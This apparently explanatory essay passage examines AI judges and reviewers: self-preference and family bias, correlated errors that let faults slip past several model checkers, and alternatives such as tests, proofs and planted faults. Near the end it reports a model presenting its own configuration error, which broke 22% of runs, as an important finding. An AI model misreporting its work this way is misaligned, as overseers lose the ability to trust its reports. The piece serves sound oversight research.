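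Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges also underrate models better than themselves, because they reject correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. This is a problem for nested oversight, where each overseer assesses a somewhat stronger system.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference among eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Every model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model that writes good answers would not look biased simply for ranking them highly.

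All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, so the models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to their own names. An earlier study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, found that GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own summaries than two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

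Using a related model as the judge may not prevent favouritism. In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. If each judge had favoured only its own answer, including the related model's answer would have roughly halved this figure. Ansari and colleagues caution that they would need more models per family to separate self-preference from family preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found signs of family preference among models that judge both images and text.

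Doctors have not finished reviewing the medical answers, so nobody knows yet whether each model judged its own answers more accurately than its seven rivals did. Other studies suggest that self-preference is less universal. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of it comes from uncertainty, because a model that got a hard question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. When the researchers used models of similar ability as a baseline, measured self-preference almost vanished on mathematics problems but remained significant for 7 of 11 models on a broad multiple-choice test.

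*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own work, nine were biased against it and three showed little bias either way. Some of this disagreement may come from how bias is measured. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Developers therefore need to test a judge in the same way they plan to use it.

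Models may also prefer their own work to a person's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models at the research group Epoch AI on the group's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, but the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the payment company let such a model choose between an engineer's repair and its own, the company could end up with worse software, and a second model with the same preference would not catch the mistake.

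### Is a more different checker also a weaker one?

Customers can easily buy a second reviewer from another company, but the benefit depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all faults, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the share that both miss is

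p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The researchers tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

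The next table applies the formula to the payment company. The first reviewer always misses 10% of faults, and the second reviewer varies.

| Second reviewer | Faults it misses | Correlation with the first | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Completely independent, much less accurate | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |

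Switching to a reviewer from another model family helps if the new reviewer is equally accurate, but the benefit disappears if it misses 15% of faults instead of 10%. A check whose errors are completely independent of the first reviewer's helps much more, and can be the best choice even if it misses 30% of faults.

Among language models, diversity and accuracy often conflict, because the most accurate models tend to make the most similar mistakes. In debate with self-play, the critic is the same model as the writer, so it may miss the same errors.

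A weaker model can still supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes, although this relationship was much weaker after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. Among questions that the smaller model got right but the larger one got wrong even after training on correct answers, the larger model got 42% right when trained on the smaller model's labels instead.

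### Checks that fail in other ways

The company could also give its reviewers different information. One might read the new code while another compares trial refunds with the original orders. A bug that refunds an order twice could look harmless in the code but still show up as missing money. Even two copies of the same model might catch different faults this way, although the second reviewer needs a realistic trial and access to payment records.

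Looking inside a model is not enough to make a check independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that when they used probes of the models' internals instead of the models' written answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

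Automated tests and computer-checked proofs do not depend on what a model notices. A test can request the same refund twice and check the balance, and a proof can show that the program never refunds an order twice. But both check only the written requirements. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may put the same misunderstanding into both, so people still have to check the requirements. A full proof may also take too much work for software that changes every day.

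Logic can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two claims that can't both be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both claims in the same pair, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true one too. The check shows that they share at least six errors, but it misses the other four because both models accepted only the false claim in those pairs.

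The researchers also trained a detector to find these hidden cases from the models' activations. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, but the detectors they tried scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Training a reviewer to be harsher doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the Red Queen Gödel Machine's reviewer became too strict with papers written by humans after this kind of training.

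People can measure how much the reviewers' errors overlap by testing them on known faults. Suppose the payment company's engineers plant 100 faults in test code. If its three reviewers make independent errors, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fault gets past all of them. If they act as a single reviewer on 30% of the faults, the chance is about 96%. Even this small test would probably reveal the overlap, though the company would need many more faults to measure it precisely.

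People who check samples of real work can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Another AI reviewer might have accepted that explanation.

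AI judges can replace only some human checking. Kohli cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of known answers required by at most half. The checkers for the most advanced models will often be no more capable than the systems they check, so people will still have to supply many of those answers. This will be hardest for work that people don't understand well enough to label, which is also where they most need AI checkers.
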